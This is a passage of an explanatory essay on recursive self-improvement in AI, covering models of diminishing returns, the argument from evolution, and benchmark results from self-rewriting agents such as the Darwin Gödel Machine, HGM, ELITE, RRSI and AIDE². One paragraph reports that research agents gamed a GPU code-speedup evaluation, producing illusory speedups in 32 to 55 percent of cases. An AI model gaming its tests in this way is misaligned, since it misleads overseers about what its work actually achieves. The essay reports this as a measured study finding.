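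GP provides evidence about r but almost none about s. An evolved program plays no part in the search, so s is 1 by construction. The long waits late in a GP run show that improvements get harder to find, but they can't show how much a system that did its own searching would gain from each improvement.

Progress can also stall completely if the gains shrink fast enough. Yudkowsky describes a case in which w units of work improve a system by only log w. A million units of work then yield a gain of about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). Adding that gain to the million and calculating again raises the result by only about 0.00001. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

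#### Estimates from human research

Thorstad's main evidence is that human research gets harder. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed to sustain that rate rose 18-fold.

The 18-fold rise in research over 43 years was spread across 21 doublings, since chips doubled in capacity about every two years. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more research than the one before, so r was about 1.14. The true figure was probably higher, because chip designers also had faster computers over time. Still, if AI systems did the research, doubling computing speed might make them much more than 14% faster.

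The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered such a case in 1985, and the philosopher Toby Ord retells it in a 2026 essay on the mathematics of RSI. If AI researchers keep improving chips and each doubling of chip speed makes those researchers twice as fast, the first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling took 14% more work than the last, they would still need only about 4.7 years.

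Bottlenecks change the result. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Suppose this applies to the AI researchers. The first time the part that can speed up doubles in speed, the whole process becomes 1.82 times faster. The sixth time, the whole process becomes only 1.12 times faster than it was after the fifth, which is no longer enough to offset the 14% rise in difficulty. A high initial value of s is therefore no evidence that it will stay high.

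Thorstad makes the same reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, Chalmers said that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that many people as intelligent as Turing couldn't have designed a computer.

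Historical evidence has the opposite weakness. Yudkowsky notes that people made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could use its gains to make such changes to itself. Past research, like GP, is therefore better evidence about r than about s.

Whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used to measure progress. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in the Elo ratings of chess programs. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the same programs improved exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring a system's ability to improve itself.

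#### The minimum time per cycle

With r = 2 and s = 3, the twentieth improvement takes 20 minutes, which is unrealistic if the system has to train and test a new model each time. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them have a finite sum, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have a finite sum, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't.

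Any fixed minimum for the generation time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time. If a round takes at least a week, the system in the example reaches that limit at its fifth improvement and can make only one a week from then on. This makes an explosion less abrupt, but it doesn't make self-improvement stall. If each weekly round triples the system's ability, growth is still exponential, and if the factor increases from week to week, growth is faster than exponential.

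Perry later noticed another limit on how much a system gains from improving itself first. Suppose one solver has spent a day improving itself and an otherwise identical one hasn't, and both then face a problem that takes a month. The second solver can spend a day making the same improvements first, so it finishes only a day behind. This limits the first solver's lead, but not how capable both can become.

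### The argument from biological evolution

Evolution seems to be a counterexample to the claim that blind search always stalls. Random variation and natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of brains, so enough search by a computer should be able to produce it too. Intelligent guidance should reduce the amount of search needed.

Yudkowsky also uses evolution as evidence about r. The steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* both brought large gains in ability, but the second didn't take ten times as long as the first. Improvements to intelligence don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find, at least in this case.

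Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set out the main objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligent observers can exist only where evolution has produced them. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a billion billion planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still appear somewhere, and everyone who asked how it arose would live on one of the rare planets where it did. People would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether this was common or extremely rare. How much this weakens the evidence depends on disputed principles for reasoning from one's own existence, some of which favour the view that intelligence evolves easily.

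The same selection effect weakens the evidence from human ancestors. If several very unlikely steps all had to happen before a planet became uninhabitable, then on the planets where they all did, they must have happened fairly quickly, so their speed is weak evidence of how likely they were.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at animals outside the human line, since human existence doesn't depend on how intelligent those animals became. Crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. This suggests that evolution can produce some complex abilities fairly reliably once animals have nervous systems. It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, which seems to have evolved only once.

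Even if evolution was likely to succeed, it may have used far more search than anyone could run on a computer. Bostrom later estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time. Simulating that many for a billion years, at a thousand operations per neuron per second, would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 10¹⁹ years. A computer search could probably skip most of this computation, because natural selection didn't select specifically for intelligence and most of those neurons belonged to insects, but nobody knows how much it could skip.

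## What self-rewriting agents have achieved

Language-model agents can now edit their own source code, so researchers can test the argument about self-improvement directly. Their experiments can support three claims: that an agent can improve its own code, as judged by the tests that guided the changes; that the gains transfer to new tasks; and that an improved agent is better at making the next improvement. Only the ability to make improvements can compound, so only the third claim contradicts the sceptics' premise that no improvement makes a system sufficiently better at searching for further improvements.

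*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also defines RSI by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Few systems meet this definition. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the part of a system that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that a Gödel machine requires with tests. Their system, DGM, starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

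1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Discard the new agent if it can no longer edit code.
4. Otherwise, test it on programming tasks and add it to the archive.

The language model never changes. Neither do the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, because those rules are outside the code the agents can edit.

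Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks require changes to real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

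The gains transferred unevenly to a newer model and between benchmarks. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, while one evolved on Polyglot added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

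Zhang and colleagues also disabled parts of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

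The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned them.

The last row is the best evidence in these experiments that self-improvement can compound. When the starting agent wrote every change, the search ended 10 or 11 points lower than the full system, and only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap on that benchmark is probably not just luck.

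However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent. An agent that can edit one passage at a time will naturally write better changes than one that has to replace whole files. The result shows that early improvements helped with later ones, but not that they helped enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding more.

### Which agents have good descendants

DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with how good their descendants became. The score-based measures that guided DGM and a similar system correlated with the descendants' success at only 0.27 to 0.44. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some of the best descendants came from agents with mediocre scores.

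Their own system, HGM, therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

estimate = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 24 of 60, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its children pass 36 of 60. A has the better score, but the combined success rate of agent and children is 45% for A and 57.5% for B, so HGM is more likely to choose B as the next parent. This estimate correlated with the descendants' success at 0.63 to 0.78. HGM found better agents than earlier methods while using less processor time.

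Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a score from a few dozen tasks measures any ability only roughly. Even so, a rising score on programming tasks is weak evidence that an agent is getting better at improving itself.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds on HGM by giving the agent more evidence before each edit. The agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. With this method, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues also prove that such comparisons speed up the search, but their proof treats each component of an agent as simply right or wrong, so correcting any component always brings the agent closer to the ideal one. That landscape has no local optima, so the proof doesn't show whether real agents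 get stuck.

### The cost of checking a candidate

Testing takes up most of the computation in these searches. Ren and colleagues asked whether a system could do without it. In each round of their method, ELITE, a language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of the code. The model then compares the seven programs and writes a new version that combines the changes that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs and has the required parts.

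They compared ELITE with DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and then tried the resulting agents on two other sets. All the figures are for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs, while the resources listed for DGM and HGM come from their original runs:

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task attempts during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
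| Tokens, in millions | – | 2,900 | 2,100 | 80 |
| Hours | – | 43 | 16 | 5 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM had used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose among agents, and almost none of their gains carried over to the other two sets. ELITE used no task results, so it had no scores to overfit. It relied on other checks, and without them its final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the starting agent.

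Ren and colleagues also measured the scores along one ELITE run after it had finished. The first accepted version raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the rest of the ten-round run added only five points. Six of the seven changes in that first successful round each reached at least 76.7% alone. The gains look more like repairs to a weak starting agent than like compounding improvement.

Smaller improvements also take more tests to detect. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks, measuring the difference between them with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 independent attempts per agent. Halving the error takes four times as many. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed, but DGM tested even its most promising SWE-bench agents on only 200 tasks. A search that relies on small samples will keep some changes that do nothing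 and discard some that help.

### Gains that disappear on other tasks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, looked for a way to keep the tests but prevent overfitting. A language model edited an agent's scaffold, and a search kept the edits that worked. Their method, regularized recursive self-improvement (RRSI), adds several restrictions:

- Each new version may contain only a limited number of edits, and the limit falls as the run goes on.
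- A critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers, before they can earn a high score.
- A version that scores well below the best so far can't replace the current one, with an allowance for noise.
- An edit that makes the agent use more tokens must raise the score enough to justify them.
- The search tries to delete components that have stopped helping.

For the token rule, let ΔS be the gain in score and ΔC the proportional rise in tokens. When the gain is larger than the noise, the search accepts the edit only if

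ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where β₀ and β₁ are constants that set how much extra cost is tolerable.

In the main comparison, the search used 120 legal tasks. Xia and colleagues then tested the final scaffolds on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work:

| Scaffold | Tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
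| Search without the restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks but 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on its own tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. Two of the four published methods that Xia and colleagues tested for comparison scored below the starting scaffold on the other benchmarks.

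Less of the gain carried over in programming, where a search on one benchmark raised its score by 6.0 points but the SWE-bench Verified score by only 1.8. The improved legal scaffold also used 55% more tokens per attempt, so some of its gain may come from doing more work on each task. These experiments are good evidence that scaffold improvements can transfer, but they don't test whether those improvements compound, because the model that proposed the edits worked outside the scaffold it was improving, and the experiments didn't measure whether a better scaffold led to better proposals.

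### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested all three claims with a system called AIDE². It applies the loop to agents that do AI research, and it has two levels. At the lower level, a research agent spends a fixed budget improving a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. At the upper level, another agent rewrites the research agent. The grade of a rewritten agent a is

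g(a) = (r₁ + … + r_T)/T,

where T is the number of tasks and rₜ is the score of the agent's final solution to task t on data that the agent never saw. The system accepts a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far, and the next rewrite starts from that version. All agents have the same budget for each task, so an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more.

The research agent started as AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of an older agent from Weco AI, the researchers' employer. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had worked on for two years, had a grade of 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

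The original version, AIDE₀, was a hill climber that always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five broad strategies, and every fifth step it reworks the best solution under a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. The system found this remedy for a stuck search itself. It also tried a more traditional remedy, island populations with crossover, but that version's grade was 0.021 below the best at the time.

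One accepted change repaired a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on every test case of a task whenever one case failed. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from the repair. This can't explain the results on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
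| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, and MLE-Bench and FML-Bench cover machine learning. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the production agent was clear on ALE-Bench, less certain on the weather task, where the production agent's results varied widely, and within the margin of error on the other two. Nearly all the gains on three of the benchmarks came by step 47.

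AIDE₈₅ also cheated less than AIDE₀ on a separate set of tasks, which involved speeding up small pieces of code for graphics processors. Srikanth and colleagues used the resulting code to train a real model, and counted a result as cheating if the code crashed or most of the measured speedup disappeared. The cheating rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for the production agent and 32% for AIDE₈₅. AIDE₈₅'s prompts include a reminder that hidden data will determine the score, which may have helped, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

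### How many improvements chance would produce

Seven acceptances sound like sustained progress, but a search that makes no use of earlier results would also keep setting records. Srikanth and colleagues don't make this comparison, but the calculation is short. Suppose the starting agent and the 99 rewrites all draw their grades independently from the same distribution, with no ties. The kth agent then has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so the average number of new records after the first agent is

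1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Seven or more records would occur about 11% of the time. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. Records should also become rarer as a run goes on, and the second half should average 0.7. The main run had two there, but two or more would occur about 15% of the time.

The real run didn't meet these assumptions. Rewrites with bugs got no grade, so there were fewer than 100 draws. With 80 draws, the average would be 4.0. The proposals also weren't independent, because each one edited the best version so far. The starting agent may not have been typical of the agents that followed.

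Independent draws would produce just as many records even if every difference in grade were real, so the calculation doesn't show that the improvements were luck. The benchmark results are separate evidence that the gains were real. But we can't tell from the number of acceptances whether the search built on its earlier successes, let alone whether its gains compounded. Srikanth and colleagues didn't compare the run with 99 independent rewrites of AIDE₀ using the same resources, which would have directly tested whether building on earlier versions helped.

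### Testing a discovered agent as the improver

Improvements in the main AIDE² run couldn't have compounded, because Weco's production agent, rather than the agents it discovered, did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which AIDE₄₇ and the production agent each tried to improve AIDE₄₇, in three runs of 50 steps each.

The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, so AIDE₄₇ may have been faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the runs varied a lot and more runs would have been too expensive.

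The result doesn't contradict DGM's evidence for compounding. DGM's improved agents had to beat a deliberately crude starting agent, while AIDE₄₇ had to beat a good one that people had developed for two years. AIDE₄₇ may also have had little room to show an advantage. The original run ended at almost the same grade, 0.778, so all these searches may have been near the limit of what a better scaffold could do with the same model and budget.

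*Hyperagents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its system improves "its own ability to improve". Part of the evidence comes from the code that the system wrote for itself. Without being told to, the system added ways to track its own performance, diagnose its faults and store what it had learned for later versions. These additions could plausibly make later improvements easier to find, but testing this requires comparing how fast the system improves with and without them, not just reading the code.

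### Evolutionary search or better models

AI companies now use the term RSI for much more than agents that edit their own scaffolds. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn, and notes that companies are starting to pursue it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for any process in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. In the narrowest sense, this means writing better code and designs, but it also covers AI systems that improve their training data or divide work among specialised agents. Xia and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, use the term more narrowly, for repeated edits of a scaffold around an unchanging model.

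Under the broad definition, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time and Karpathy's experiments with an agent that edits training code both count as small steps of RSI. Evolutionary search is only one way to find such improvements, and the improved model is still trained by gradient descent.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) separates changes to a model's weights from changes to its scaffold, which are usually faster and easier to reverse. The systems tested here changed only the scaffold, and this sometimes helped as much as using a better model. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE₀. Part of the difference came from AIDE₀'s long prompts, which exceeded the models' limits and ended 48 of its runs early. On MLE-Bench,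 AIDE₈₅ made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

Over a longer period, better models have raised scores more than evolving scaffolds has. In 2025, two weeks of evolution took DGM's agent to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, in experiments by Xia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 82.0% with an unevolved scaffold, and RRSI added 1.8 points. The comparison is inexact because the starting scaffolds and numbers of tasks differed, but the 32-point gap between the two models' scores is far larger than anything RRSI added.

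A system that could also retrain its own model might gain much more from each round, but each trial would then include a training run. Zhang and colleagues left retraining out of DGM because it would add computation and complexity.
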